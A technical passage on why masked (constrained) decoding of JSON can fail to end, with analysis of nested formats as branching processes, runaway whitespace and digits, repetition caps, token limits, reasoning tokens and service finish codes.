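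They propose two remedies, but neither applies directly to a masked loop. One is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step, even if it is unlikely. The mask forbids the end token inside an unfinished JSON object, so the decoder would instead have to keep a token that leads towards a complete output, such as a closing brace or quotation mark.

The other remedy changes the model's output layer so that the end token's probability can only rise. At step $t$ it is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{t+1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant chosen in advance. With $\varepsilon = 0.0025$, the value used for GPT-2, the end token's probability exceeds one half after about 277 tokens, and greedy decoding must then select it. All outputs ended within the limit, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20.92 to 27.25. Under a mask, the new layer would do nothing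 to end generation until the output is complete. It scales all other tokens down by the same factor, and renormalising over the allowed ones cancels that factor, so the balance between newline and brace does not change.

### Nesting as a branching process

In a flat loop, one successful exit is enough. Nested formats are harder to finish because each new level adds parts that the model still has to write. Take a format in which a value is either a number or an array of exactly two values, and suppose that the model chooses an array with probability $a$, regardless of what it has written so far. The probability $q$ that a value is ever finished then satisfies

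$$q = (1-a) + a q^2,$$

since the value is either a number, which ends at once, or an array, which ends only if both of its elements do. The equation has the solutions 1 and $(1-a)/a$, and the smaller one is correct:

$$q = \min\left(1, \frac{1-a}{a}\right).$$

We can see why by first limiting how deeply values can nest. At $a = 0.6$, the model writes a plain number with probability 0.4. Allowing one level of arrays raises the probability of finishing to $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.4^2 = 0.496$, two levels to 0.548 and three to 0.580. As the depth limit increases, this probability approaches two thirds, so one run in three never ends, even though the model chooses a number 40% of the time. In a flat loop with a 40% chance of exiting at each step, a run would end after two or three steps on average.

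Up to $a = 0.5$, every run ends, but the outputs grow quickly as $a$ approaches 0.5. The average number of values, counting the arrays themselves, is $1/(1-2a)$, which is 5 at $a = 0.4$, 50 at $a = 0.49$ and infinite at $a = 0.5$.

The theory behind this calculation goes back to Booth and Thompson's *Applying Probability Measures to Abstract Languages* (1973), which attaches a probability to each rule of a grammar and derives the conditions under which the probabilities of all strings sum to one. An appendix to *Precise n-gram Probabilities from Stochastic Context-free Grammars* describes their test, which uses a matrix of how many copies of symbol Y one expansion of symbol X produces on average, for each pair X and Y. If the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below 1, generation ends with probability one. If it is above 1, some probability goes to derivations that never finish.

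In the two-element format, the matrix is the single number $2a$. The appendix analyses a grammar of this kind and also counts the boundary case, $2a = 1$, as inconsistent. By the formula above, generation in that case still ends with probability one, although the expected length is infinite.

Arrays of variable length need two symbols, one for a value and one for the rest of an array after an element. A value becomes an array with probability $a$. The rest adds a comma and another value with probability $c$, or closes the array. The rules and the average numbers of new symbols are:

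| Symbol | Expansion | New values | New rests |
|---|---|---|---|
| value | number, or `[` value rest | $a$ | $a$ |
| rest | `,` value rest, or `]` | $c$ | $c$ |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is $a + c$, so some runs never end when $a + c$ exceeds 1. By the same method as before, the probability that a value is finished is $\min(1, (1-a)/c)$. Suppose that one value in five is an array ($a = 0.2$) and that the model continues an array with probability 0.85 ($c = 0.85$), for an average of 6.7 elements. A flat array with these lengths would always end, but with nesting, $a + c = 1.05$ and about 6% of runs never finish.

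A real model's probabilities change with context. JSON rarely nests deeply, so a model will probably open fewer arrays as the depth grows, and this may bring it back below the threshold. But a long run of opening brackets can also make another one more likely, for the same reason as a run of newlines.

### Tight models under a mask

The proof that transformers are tight does not cover masked decoding. It relies on every token having a positive probability, and Du and colleagues note that it does not extend to models that assign exact zeros. A mask assigns exact zeros at almost every step. For finite automata, though, a similar argument restores the guarantee, provided that the decoder samples from the full masked distribution and the automaton is trim at the level of tokens:

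1. The scores have upper and lower limits, so there is a number $\varepsilon > 0$ such that the model gives every token at least probability $\varepsilon$. Masking only raises the probability of the tokens that remain.
2. If the automaton has $m$ states, each of them has a path to an accepting state with fewer than $m$ tokens. Together with the end token, the model can therefore finish within $m$ steps from anywhere.
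3. It does so with a probability of at least $\varepsilon^m$.
4. The probability that the run is still going after $k$ blocks of $m$ steps is at most $(1-\varepsilon^m)^k$, which tends to zero.

This agrees with a theorem of Du and colleagues for models that are probabilistic finite automata. Such a model is tight exactly when every reachable state has a path to an end. In their example of a failure, the model can switch from writing a's to writing b's, after which it can never stop, and only a third of its runs end.

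The guarantee is weak in practice. In the automaton for `{"n":42}`, the model can finish from any state within five steps. If each allowed token has a probability of at least 0.001, the proof guarantees only a probability of at least $10^{-15}$ that the run ends within the next five steps. The bound is better for the digits alone, because the closing brace is available at every step. The model would still be writing digits after 500 of them in at most 61% of runs.

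For nested formats the argument breaks down at its second step. The number of tokens needed to finish grows with the number of open brackets, so no fixed $m$ works for the whole run. A small example is enough to show that masking can then destroy tightness. Take a model that assigns the same probabilities at every step, whatever the text:

| Token | Unmasked | Masked, at the start of a value |
|---|---|---|
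| `[` | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| `1` | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| `,` | 0.2 | 0 |
| `]` | 0.2 | 0 |
| end token | 0.1 | 0 |

Without a mask, the model mostly writes nonsense, but it is tight (its runs end with probability 1) because each step ends the run with probability 0.1. We then add an exact mask for the format in which a value is either `1` or an array of two values. At the start of each value, the mask allows only `[` and `1`, whose probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.4. Everywhere else, it allows only one token. Generation is now the branching process with $a = 0.6$, so a third of the runs never end, even though the grammar has no unproductive symbols, every prefix has a completion, and the mask contains no errors.

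Alpay and Senturk remark that sampling with a mask gives a distribution over the strings of the grammar, which is true only if the masked process ends with probability one. In this example, the probabilities of all valid strings add up to two thirds. In the model's own distribution over valid outputs they add up to one, because that distribution contains only finished texts. Methods that weight tokens by their chance of completion are meant to approximate this distribution.

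A limit on the nesting depth also closes the gap, since it leaves finitely many states. Outputs can still be long, because ten levels of nested two-element arrays can hold 1,024 numbers.

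## Runaway whitespace and other unbounded fields

Standard JSON contains all the loops described so far. The grammar in its current definition, RFC 8259 (Bray, 2017, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*), sets no maximum on anything that can repeat. An engine that follows this grammar exactly will let a model write blank lines, digits or array items until the request reaches its token limit.

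### Where JSON sets no limit

The grammar allows any number of spaces, tabs, newlines and carriage returns around the whole value and around each of the six structural characters `{`, `}`, `[`, `]`, `:` and `,`. The object `{"n":42}` therefore has six gaps that can hold whitespace: before the opening brace, before and after the key, before and after the number, and after the closing brace. The automaton used earlier for this object left out this whitespace, which adds a loop at each gap.

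Runaway whitespace does the least harm after the closing brace. The object is complete there, so the mask allows the end token as well as whitespace. If the model writes newlines up to the token limit, the output still parses, and the user loses only time and money. Anywhere else, reaching the limit leaves an unfinished object, or only whitespace if the loop began before the opening brace.

A JSON string can hold any number of characters, including spaces, but not a raw newline or tab, which must be escaped as `\n` or `\t`. If an engine follows the standard, a long run of raw newlines must be outside any string, so a limit on string length won't stop it.

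Numbers can have unlimited digits before the decimal point, after it and in the exponent. Arrays can have any number of items, objects can have any number of members, and both can nest to any depth.

A schema removes only part of this freedom, since it can fix the keys and types but leave the length of every string unlimited. Limiting a number's value does not limit its length either. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* contains a weather schema with a temperature between -130 and 130. The range rules out a fourth digit before the decimal point, but it allows 72.5 to be followed by any number of zeros.

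The same guide has a schema for the parts of a web page, in which each element has a list of child elements. Every element can end because its list may be empty, unlike the chain of records that always needed another node. But the schema limits neither the number of children nor the depth. OpenAI restricts schemas to ten levels of nesting, but this doesn't limit the depth of the output, because the definition of an element refers to itself and a schema with few levels can therefore describe pages of any depth.

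According to Bray, the JSON standard allows a program that reads JSON to limit the size of the text, the depth of nesting, the range and precision of numbers and the length of strings. A program that writes JSON must follow the grammar but need not be able to write every possible JSON text, so an engine that caps each repetition still produces standard JSON.

### JSON mode without a request for JSON

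OpenAI introduced JSON mode in 2023 (OpenAI, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). It requires the output to be valid JSON but not to match a particular schema. The developer turns it on with a setting separate from the prompt, so JSON can be required even when nothing in the prompt asks for it.

The prompt in the previous section's example of a run of newlines included a request for JSON. If the prompt is instead "Who won the World Series in 2020?", with no mention of JSON, nothing in the context makes an opening brace likely, so the model is even more prone to write one newline after another.

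As of August 2026, OpenAI's guide tells developers always to ask for JSON in one of the messages, because the model may otherwise produce "an unending stream of whitespace" until it reaches the token limit. An older version of the warning, in *Class ChatCompletionCreateParams.ResponseFormat*, a reference page for a Java library, adds that the request will seem "stuck". OpenAI's main API reference says only that the model won't generate JSON without an instruction to do so.

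OpenAI has also added an API check that returns an error if the string "JSON" appears nowhere in the context. This catches a forgotten instruction, but a prompt with no such instruction would still pass if it contained, say, an article about JSON.

The problem can occur in Structured Outputs, which OpenAI launched in August 2024 to enforce a schema, as well as in JSON mode. Willison, in *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders on why developers have to switch on strict enforcement themselves. One reason he gives is that failures under both modes are rarer but worse. A confused model can write "technically valid output forever without ever closing the object". The developer may then wait a minute for the request to reach its limit, and pays for all the useless tokens.

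Sanders suggests that a developer with a very difficult schema might prefer to turn off strict enforcement and accept more frequent but faster failures. He expects strict enforcement to be the right choice in 99% of cases. He gives that figure as a recommendation and doesn't say how often loops occur.

### Loops that users have reported

Outlines has the best-documented history of runaway whitespace. In April 2024, its default let the model generate any number of line breaks and spaces in JSON. On 25 April, rlouf (2024), in *Provide more restrictive defaults for white space patterns in JSON*, described repeated newlines as a common issue that led many users to change the whitespace setting themselves. On 24 May 2024, the default became a single optional space.

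The description of the change gives the example of a model that has to indent a line by 12 spaces but assigns a high probability to a thirteenth, then to a fourteenth, and never stops. Indentation is prone to this error because the model has to count the spaces already written, and the grammar accepts any number. The description calls structured generation the only complete solution to repetition. This is right for whitespace, since a model can't repeat what the mask blocks, but the change left other fields without a limit.

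Numbers were one of these unbounded fields. The user report *For structuring JSON, I find the numbers (float/integers) are problematic* describes decimal fields in Outlines that filled with endless zeros. Another user saw similar output in about 70% of runs with a compressed 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, even when using the example schema and prompt from the project's instructions. Outlines then added optional limits on the number of digits.

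Llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, had a related problem with numbers. *JSON schema conversion*, a change to its code for turning schemas into grammars, limited the number of digits. It gives the example of a model that starts writing one third as a decimal and continues with 0.333333. This can happen even when the model makes no mistake, because no finite decimal equals one third. Every further 3 makes the number more accurate, so there is no natural place to stop.

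These cases involve small or older models, but similar reports exist for larger ones. In *Structured output returned 138 k blank/newline characters in JSON response*, a GPT-5.1 user describes a response that began with valid data and continued with about 138,000 blank characters. The parser failed with "EOF while parsing an object", which means the text ended inside an object, so the blanks were probably between parts of the object and outside any string.

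Another forum user blamed the prompt, which asked for an array at the top level and a Markdown summary after the JSON. Structured Outputs allows neither, because the top level must be an object and only whitespace may follow it. The prompt also said to leave out optional fields with no content, a conflict the user didn't mention, since Structured Outputs requires a schema to list every field as required. If the model had tried to close a card early, Structured Outputs would have blocked the closing brace and allowed only a comma or whitespace. This could plausibly have started the loop, although the report doesn't include the schema or the text just before the blanks.

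The user report *JSON Schema causes issues with Gemini Pro/Flash* describes Google's Gemini models repeating tokens up to the 512-token limit. The schema had four fields, a boolean, an integer and two strings. The user had set the temperature to zero, which makes decoding greedy and any loop harder to leave. A respondent got a proper answer with JSON mode switched off and reported the problem to the engineers. The user later found that the problem disappeared after switching to Google's newer library. How the old library sent the request may have contributed, but nobody in the discussion identified the cause.

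Some reports of broken JSON don't concern loops. In *Structured model outputs (Responses API) returning invalid JSON 80% of the time*, a user described missing commas and brackets in about 80% of requests and included a log entry from 29 March 2026. Another user suspected endless whitespace and wrote that such loops had occurred for more than two years. But extra whitespace doesn't remove a comma, and an exact mask would not let the model skip one, so the errors as described suggest a fault in the mask or in later processing. A forum member who had not been able to trigger the problem asked for a reproducible example.

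These user reports show that loops happen, but not how often. People post about failures and rarely about successful requests, and most of the threads don't include the full output. Sanders's statement and developers' changes to default settings are stronger evidence that the problem recurs.

### Capping each repetition

The simplest remedy is to change the grammar. Where the standard allows whitespace any number of times, the engine can allow at most one space. In regular expressions, a star means any number of repetitions, a question mark means none or one, and `{0,2}` means none to two. The current pattern for an integer in outlines-core, the library that converts schemas for Outlines, is

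`(-)?(0|[1-9][0-9]*)`

With a limit of three digits, it becomes

`(-)?(0|[1-9][0-9]{0,2})`

After the third digit, the mask excludes further digits, so the model has to continue with whatever follows the number, no matter how probable another digit is.

The two engines below impose different limits by default. The llama.cpp column describes the converter after the change that introduced the digit cap.

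| Repetition | outlines-core 0.2.14 | llama.cpp after *JSON schema conversion* |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace in a gap | one space by default | one space by default |
| Digits before the decimal point | no default limit; the schema can set one | 16 by default |
| Digits after the decimal point | no default limit; the schema can set one | 16 by default |
| Characters in a string | no default limit; `maxLength` sets one | no default limit; `maxLength` sets one |
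| Items in an array | no default limit; `maxItems` sets one | no default limit; `maxItems` sets one |
| Recursion | three levels by default | no limit |

The llama.cpp developers describe their cap as 15 digits, but the rule allows one digit followed by up to 15 more, for a total of 16. In a code comment, they say the single-space rule is there to stop the model from "running away" in whitespace.

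Later versions of llama.cpp may allow more whitespace. The tests in its *tool-call* change refer to a "relaxed newline space rule", which suggests that the developers brought some line breaks back. Outlines' *JSON structured generation* documentation still allows a single optional space by default, and warns that small models tend to loop if a user's own pattern allows unlimited spacing.

The same schema can have different limits on two servers, because a server may not use the engine a user expects. According to llama.cpp's *llguidance.md*, llama.cpp built with llguidance sends JSON Schema requests to that engine instead of using its own grammars. The caps in llama.cpp's converter then no longer apply. Similarly, vLLM, a program that serves models to many users at once, can run a separate engine such as Outlines.

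OpenAI's hosted service gives developers fewer settings. Its guide lists `maxItems` for arrays and regular expressions for strings. The guide omits `maxLength` from its supported string keywords but includes it in a list of extra keywords that fine-tuned models don't support, which implies that other models do. The guide's example pattern for a username, `^@[a-zA-Z0-9_]+$`, sets no maximum length. A developer could replace the plus sign with `{1,20}` if the service accepts counted repetition.

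### When caps guarantee a complete output

Capping individual fields makes loops shorter, but only capping every repetition and recursion in the format gives a guarantee. The format then contains finitely many strings. Let $N$ be the length in bytes of the longest one. Suppose the mask is exact and every ordinary token adds at least one byte.

1. At every step, the text is a valid prefix, so some complete output begins with it. It can't be longer than $N$ bytes.
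2. After $k$ ordinary tokens, the text has at least $k$ bytes. The model can therefore write at most $N$ such tokens.
3. Because the mask is exact, it always contains some token. When no ordinary token remains, it contains only the end token, and the output is complete.

Every run therefore ends with a complete output within $N+1$ tokens, counting the end token, so truncation cannot occur if the token limit is at least that high. The argument doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it covers greedy decoding and sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens, as long as the decoder applies the mask first. Under the same conditions, even a model that prefers whitespace, digits or opening brackets at every step will finish.

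With an approximate mask, the caps still stop endless repetition, but the run can reach a dead end instead.

Take a schema with a string `s` of at most 40 characters and an array `a` of at most five integers from 100 to 999. Without whitespace, the longest output has this form, where the dots stand for the rest of the string:

`{"s":"...","a":[100,200,300,400,500]}`

The text before the string's content takes 6 characters and the content takes 40. The closing quotation mark, the comma, the key `a` with its colon and the opening bracket take 7. Five integers with four commas take 19, and the two closing characters bring the total to 74. If the string contains only unescaped characters of one byte each, such as English letters and digits, a token limit of 75 is enough for every possible output. Most runs will need far fewer tokens, because one token usually covers several characters.

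Whitespace quickly raises the maximum length. The full object has 20 places where whitespace can go, 18 between its parts and one at each end. Allowing one optional space in each place brings the maximum to 94 characters, and allowing up to twelve brings it to 314. In the second case, more than three quarters of the longest output is whitespace.

The effect of a length limit also depends on how the engine counts characters. JSON allows a writer to replace a character with an escape, so the letter A may appear as `\u0041`, which takes six characters. llama.cpp's grammar counts such an escape as one character towards `maxLength`, so a string with a limit of 40 can take 240 characters in the text. Some characters, including most emoji, need two escapes, or twelve characters. If an engine counts each such pair as one character, as a reader of the decoded text would, the string can take 480.

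| Format | Longest output in bytes | Sufficient token limit |
|---|---|---|
| No whitespace, one byte per string character | 74 | 75 |
| One optional space per gap | 94 | 95 |
| Up to twelve spaces per gap | 314 | 315 |
| No whitespace, one six-character escape per string character | 274 | 275 |
| No whitespace, two escapes per string character | 514 | 515 |

A developer who wants a low limit can forbid escapes that the text doesn't need. If the grammar allowed no escapes at all, a 40-character string would need at most 160 bytes, because UTF-8 uses at most four bytes per character.

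The calculation has to use the limits that the engine enforces, which may differ from those in the schema. In the code in *JSON schema conversion*, support for a number's minimum and maximum is marked as unfinished. That version would ignore the range from 100 to 999 and apply its general cap of 16 digits, with an optional minus sign. The five integers could then take 85 characters instead of 15, which would raise the longest output without whitespace from 74 to 144 characters. A finished array could also contain numbers that the schema forbids.

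Neither set of defaults in the comparison table makes this example finite, because both engines leave strings unlimited unless the schema has a `maxLength`. One unlimited string is enough to lose the guarantee.

A finite format can still allow outputs that exceed the token limit. If the web page schema allows each element at most five children and stops the tree three levels below the first element, a page can still contain 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 elements, each with its own label and attributes. An ordinary limit of a few thousand tokens may not be enough for the longest such page. A developer can lower the caps on children and depth, raise the token limit or use an engine that accounts for how many tokens remain.

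### What the caps cost

Every cap forces the engine to count, which takes extra states in a finite automaton. An unlimited string needs one state for ordinary characters and five to track a partly written escape. A string capped at 40 characters needs 41 states for the count and five for each of the 40 positions where an escape can begin, or 241 in total.

Asadulaev puts the size of a complete table of next states at about 0.76 MB per state, so the table for this one string grows from under 5 MB to about 180 MB. An array of up to five such strings needs five times as many states, because each state has to record the item as well as the position. Engines that compute the mask during generation avoid the large table, but they still have to keep track of the position and item.

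The way a developer writes a cap can also slow down generation. One way to allow an item x up to three times is `x? x? x?`. A single x then fits any of the three slots, so there are three ways to parse the same text. With 40 slots and 20 items, there are about 138 billion. A parser that merges equivalent cases avoids most of this work, but llama.cpp's *README.md* warns that the pattern can make sampling extremely slow. *JSON schema conversion* instead nests the options as `(x (x (x)?)?)?`, which allows a second x only after the first, so each text can be parsed in only one way.

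Recursion is an even bigger problem if the engine has to turn it into a regular expression. For the nested two-element arrays of the previous section, each level's pattern contains two copies of the pattern below it, so ten levels require 1,024 copies of the number pattern. outlines-core caps recursion at three levels because even simple schemas can otherwise produce enormous expressions.

A cap can also exclude the right answer. Three levels are too few for a long chain of replies in a discussion. The digit cap in llama.cpp does less harm than one might expect because, as Bray explains, most software agrees exactly on integers only up to $2^{53}-1$, which has 16 digits. But some databases use identifiers of up to 19 digits. If a model copies a 19-digit identifier into a number field capped at 16 digits, the mask cuts off the last three. The result still parses but identifies a different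 record or none.

Some exclusions are unrelated to length. The default number pattern in outlines-core requires a plus or minus sign in the exponent, so it accepts `1.3e+9` but not `1.3e9`, although the standard allows both. This restriction does little harm because the model can still express the same value, whereas it has no alternative spelling for the shortened identifier.

The same problem is easier to see in strings. Suppose a field is limited to 40 characters and the model would otherwise write "Do not ship before the customer has confirmed the address". The output reaches "Do not ship before the customer has conf", and then the mask allows only the closing quotation mark. Near the limit, the mask also forbids tokens that are too long for the remaining space, so the model might produce a shorter, less suitable word instead of a truncated one. The model gets no warning of the limit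 from the mask. Stating the maximum in the prompt can help the model produce a shorter sentence, but doesn't ensure that it will.

The effect of whitespace caps on content is less clear. Models are trained on a lot of indented JSON, so a compact layout can force them to use tokens to which they assign low probability. In the discussion *JSON generation fails for Llama-2-7b-chat-hf*, a user who forbade all whitespace got valid JSON, but the values were `>Black•Rust` and `>Toyota`, both with stray symbols. The discussion doesn't include the same model's output with spaces allowed, so the symbols may have had another cause.

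An Outlines maintainer replied that he did not know whether the restriction was safe for all models and that the evidence was purely empirical. The comment in llama.cpp's code raises the question of whether a single-space rule might even improve quality. Neither project cites a measurement. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a large drop in accuracy when their engine forced unusual spacing, but the engine did this by forbidding tokens that span several units, which is a different restriction.

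A poorly written whitespace pattern can be worse than a strict one. Another user in the same discussion reported problems with a pattern that matches a single space, and severe problems with one that matches a space, newline or tab. Neither pattern contains a question mark, so each requires exactly one whitespace character wherever Outlines inserts the pattern. The first forces a layout such as `{ "color" : "black" }`, with a space before the colon, and the second lets the model put tabs and newlines between the parts. Adding a question mark makes the whitespace optional, so the model can omit it where it would look unusual.

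A cap on whitespace also doesn't resolve the conflict that may have caused the loop. If prose is the model's most likely output but the mask permits neither prose nor more whitespace, the model has to open an object, and it may then put the prose in the first string field. OpenAI warns that a model may invent content to fit the schema if the input is unrelated to it, and recommends telling the model what to return then. A capped format can turn an endless response into a short, valid object with useless values that a parser will accept.

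## Cutoffs at the token limit and other wrong endings

A token limit that covers the longest possible output rules out truncation. But many formats have no longest output, and developers often set a lower limit to save money, so some runs will reach the limit. The serving loop, the software that runs the model and counts its tokens, then determines what the caller receives.

### What the serving loop does at the limit

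*SynCode* includes pseudocode for a typical loop, which repeats the masked draw up to a fixed number of times and stops early if it draws the end token. After the last pass, the program returns whatever text it has without calling the engine again, so nothing checks whether the text is complete.

The mask does not depend on how many passes are left, so even on the last pass it may allow tokens that open a new object or start another word.

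In the earlier run that produces `{"n":42}`, the object takes six tokens and the end token would be the seventh. With a limit of six tokens, the loop returns the whole object but stops because it reached the limit. A service that reports why the loop stopped would describe this complete object as cut off. The same happens if the model completes an object and then writes newlines up to the limit. Only parsing the text shows whether anything is missing.

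In *SynCode*'s experiments, published in May 2025, masking removed an average of 96.07% of the syntax errors in Python and Go code. The paper attributes all the remaining errors to runs that failed to stop before the token limit. With masking, it found no syntax errors in JSON from two small models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Gemma2-2B-it.

This attribution is plausible, but a run can also reach the limit because SynCode's mask let through an invalid token and generation continued from that dead end. The count of syntax errors may also understate the number of cutoffs, because a Python program cut off between two statements still parses.

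### Reasoning tokens under the same limit

Many current models write reasoning tokens, hidden text in which they work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that these tokens count towards the same limit as the answer. A model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, and can reach the limit before it writes any visible text, in which case the developer still pays for the reasoning. OpenAI recommends that developers first trying these models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together.

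The guide contains a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning and 162 were everything else. The schema from the previous section needs 75 tokens for its longest output. Under a limit of 1,186, that output fits only if the reasoning takes no more than 1,111 tokens, and caps on the schema's fields don't restrict the reasoning.

A developer describes such a case in *GPT-5 mini returns incomplete response when using web_search_preview due to max_output_tokens limit*. The request had a strict schema and a limit of 8,000 tokens. The model used all of them on reasoning and 15 to 20 web searches, and the response contained no JSON.

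Reasoning can also loop. In *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs*, a user shows dozens of reasoning steps in which the model repeatedly confirms that its JSON will be valid, without starting to write it. The user estimates that about 30% of requests returned nothing usable and that these accounted for more than half of the spending. The prompt may have contributed, since the model's reasoning mentions contradictory formatting instructions. A mask that applies only to the answer can't end this kind of loop.

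Sometimes a cutoff leaves the caller with no text at all. A user reports in *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used* that an answer of about 500 tokens came back empty at limits of 300, 400 and 500. The service billed all the tokens as reasoning and returned text only when the limit was high enough for the whole answer. The problem affected responses that were not streamed.

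### How services report an ending

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer output that follows a developer's schema, and each response includes a code that indicates why generation stopped. The codes below come from OpenAI's guide to structured outputs, Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* and Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason*. OpenAI's two interfaces, Chat Completions and Responses, use different codes. A stop string is text chosen by the developer at which generation ends.

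| Ending | OpenAI, Chat Completions | OpenAI, Responses | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Does the schema guarantee hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ends normally | `stop` | `completed` | `end_turn` | `STOP` | Yes, apart from the faults described below |
| Token limit | `length` | `incomplete`, with reason `max_output_tokens` | `max_tokens` | `MAX_TOKENS` | No |
| Context window full | `length` | `incomplete`, with reason `max_output_tokens` | `model_context_window_exceeded` | no separate code | No |
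| Refusal | separate `refusal` field | content of type `refusal` | `refusal` | no separate code | No |
| Content filter | `content_filter` | `incomplete`, with reason `content_filter` | `refusal` | `SAFETY`, `RECITATION`, `BLOCKLIST` and others | No |
| Stop string | `stop` | `completed` | `stop_sequence` | `STOP` | No |

Stop strings are the easiest of these endings to miss, because OpenAI and Google report them with the same code as a normal ending. Anthropic uses a separate code and also returns the string that ended the run. If a developer sets `END` as a stop string and the model writes `{"day":"WEEKEND"}`, generation stops inside the value, and OpenAI and Google return the same code as for a finished object. The grammar doesn't prevent this, because the service looks for the string in the text without checking whether the object is complete.

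A cutoff or refusal does not count as a failed request. Anthropic returns a refusal with the status code for a successful request and bills the tokens. A program that checks only for failed requests would pass an incomplete object on to the next step. Anthropic suggests adding a note to truncated prose saying that it is incomplete, but adding such a note to JSON would make even a complete object fail to parse.

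When a response is streamed, the code arrives only near the end, so a program that acts on each field as it arrives can't first check how the run ended.

A schema field that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning may also trigger a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*. Anthropic suggests changing the prompt to ask for a short explanation instead, since switching to another model is not a remedy.

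The codes themselves can be wrong. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user who tested OpenAI's models found that gpt-5 always left the reason empty when it hit the limit, while gpt-5-mini filled it in. A program that checks only the reason would miss those cutoffs. In *Length Finish Reason Error despite not exceeding completion limit*, a user says the service occasionally reported hitting the length limit after only five tokens of output, mostly under heavy load.

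### Generation after a complete output

Some runs continue after the object is complete. *SynCode* gives an example of decoding without a grammar, in which the prompt for an arithmetic task contains two solved questions before the real one. LLaMA-7B answered the real question and then wrote more questions and answers, following the prompt's pattern. A mask prevents this if the format has no place for another question.

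In JSON, an exact mask allows only whitespace after the final brace, so the output still parses. The end token itself can cause problems because a chat model may have more than one, such as one that ends its turn and another that ends a document.

Suppose that after the closing brace a model assigns 97% probability to the end-of-turn token, 0.2% to a newline and 0.001% to the end-of-document token. If the engine recognises only the end-of-document token as an ending, it forbids the end-of-turn token, and the newline's probability rises to 99.5%. The mask then pushes the model into a run of blank lines. If the grammar allows no trailing whitespace, the same mistake is harmless because the end-of-document token is the only token allowed.

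The reverse mistake is worse. If the engine fails to forbid one of the end tokens inside an object, the model can stop before the object is complete, and the service still reports a normal ending.

Extra objects are harder to explain. In *Issue with Structured Outputs*, the developer of a pizza-ordering assistant describes responses with several JSON objects in a row, some identical and some slightly different. Lowering the temperature and switching to gpt-5-mini didn't help. A schema with one top-level object doesn't permit a second, so an exact mask would have prevented this if it had stayed active. Perhaps the engine stopped masking after the first object, or the developer's program joined several messages, but the developer doesn't include the raw response needed to check.

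A lenient parser can read the first object and ignore the rest. That works if the objects are identical, but if they are different versions of a pizza order, the parser has no way to pick the right one.

### Broken JSON reported as finished

According to OpenAI's guide, the text will parse if the finish reason is `stop` and the developer set no stop strings, but several users have reported text that did not parse under these conditions.

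The most detailed account is *Responses API*, in which a user describes failures of gpt-5.4-mini on 9 May 2026. The strict schema had two string fields, and the model could search both uploaded files and the web. In about one run in five, the service returned text of this form with the status `completed`:

`{"headline_summary":"...":"..."}`

The comma and the second key are missing. The closing brace is there, so this can't be a cutoff. An exact mask would have forbidden a colon after the first value.

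In the one full output that the user posted, the first value breaks off at "down 1.3", where we would expect a percent sign. Deleting everything from that point to the last letter of the second key in a valid object would produce exactly this text. So the model may have written valid JSON that later processing damaged, for instance when the service removed citation markers from the search results. This is a guess, and the user's tests neither confirm it nor rule it out.

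The user repeated the request, changing one setting at a time. Without tools, all 20 runs were valid. If the true failure rate were still 20%, that would happen by chance about 1% of the time, so the tools probably matter. Several other settings had only five runs each, and at that same failure rate, five valid runs in a row would happen by chance 33% of the time. With file search results left out of the response, there were no failures in 15 runs, but two in a later set of 20. These numbers come from one user and one kind of request, so they don't show how common the fault is in general.

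An older report, *Response_format=json_object returns invalid json with finish_reason=stop*, fits the idea of a misplaced end token better. A user of gpt-4o-mini in JSON mode received objects that were valid up to the point where they stopped. The finish reason was `stop`, although the user had set no stop strings and the outputs were well below the token limit. A respondent suggested that training had taught the model to end long answers early. That might explain why the model gave the end token a high probability, but a correct mask would have forbidden it inside an object. An engine that forces the end token at a dead end would produce the same symptom. Nobody in the discussion established the cause.

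Together AI's *Troubleshooting structured output generation* (2025) lists apparently truncated output with the code `stop` as a common symptom, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. Google does have a code for a malformed tool call (a request from the model to run an outside function). React Native Firebase, a library for using Gemini in mobile apps, also lists a code for a malformed response.

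Output that parses can still break the schema. Anthropic warns that its service doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values from a fixed list. If the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3" with a normal ending code, so Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when comparing these values. Output that matches the schema can also contain unwanted text. In *Responses API + Structured Outputs (gpt-5.6-luna)*, a user describes valid objects whose strings end with stray foreign characters or bits of reasoning.

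It is therefore worth checking the ending code first, then whether the text parses, and then whether the parsed object fits the schema. These checks don't catch a wrong value of the right type.

### More tokens, another attempt or a resumed run

When a cutoff occurs, Anthropic advises repeating the request with a higher limit. This works if the model was going to finish, and Collura and colleagues tested how far larger limits help. A higher limit can't help a run in a dead end, and it lets an endless loop use more tokens. Suppose that 5% of runs loop until they reach the limit and the rest finish after 200 tokens. If the request is retried until one run finishes, a usable answer takes about 410 tokens on average with a limit of 4,000 and about 1,040 with a limit of 16,000. The failure rate is 5% per run in both cases.

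In *Web search on Responses API breaks inline citations*, a user reports truncated JSON from gpt-4.1-mini even at the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, so they cannot raise the limit any further. An error message in the same discussion ends in a run of carriage returns, which suggests a whitespace loop. A respondent in *Structured model outputs (Responses API) returning invalid JSON 80% of the time* suspects that OpenAI follows web results with instructions that conflict with the schema. If so, repeating the search with more tokens would not remove the conflict.

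A developer using Anthropic's service may also be unable to calculate a token limit that is always high enough. The service doesn't support `maxLength` for strings or `maxItems` for arrays, so an array of strings has no maximum length. Anthropic's software libraries move such constraints into the field's description, where the model can read them but the mask doesn't enforce them. Some of the libraries then check the finished response against the original schema.

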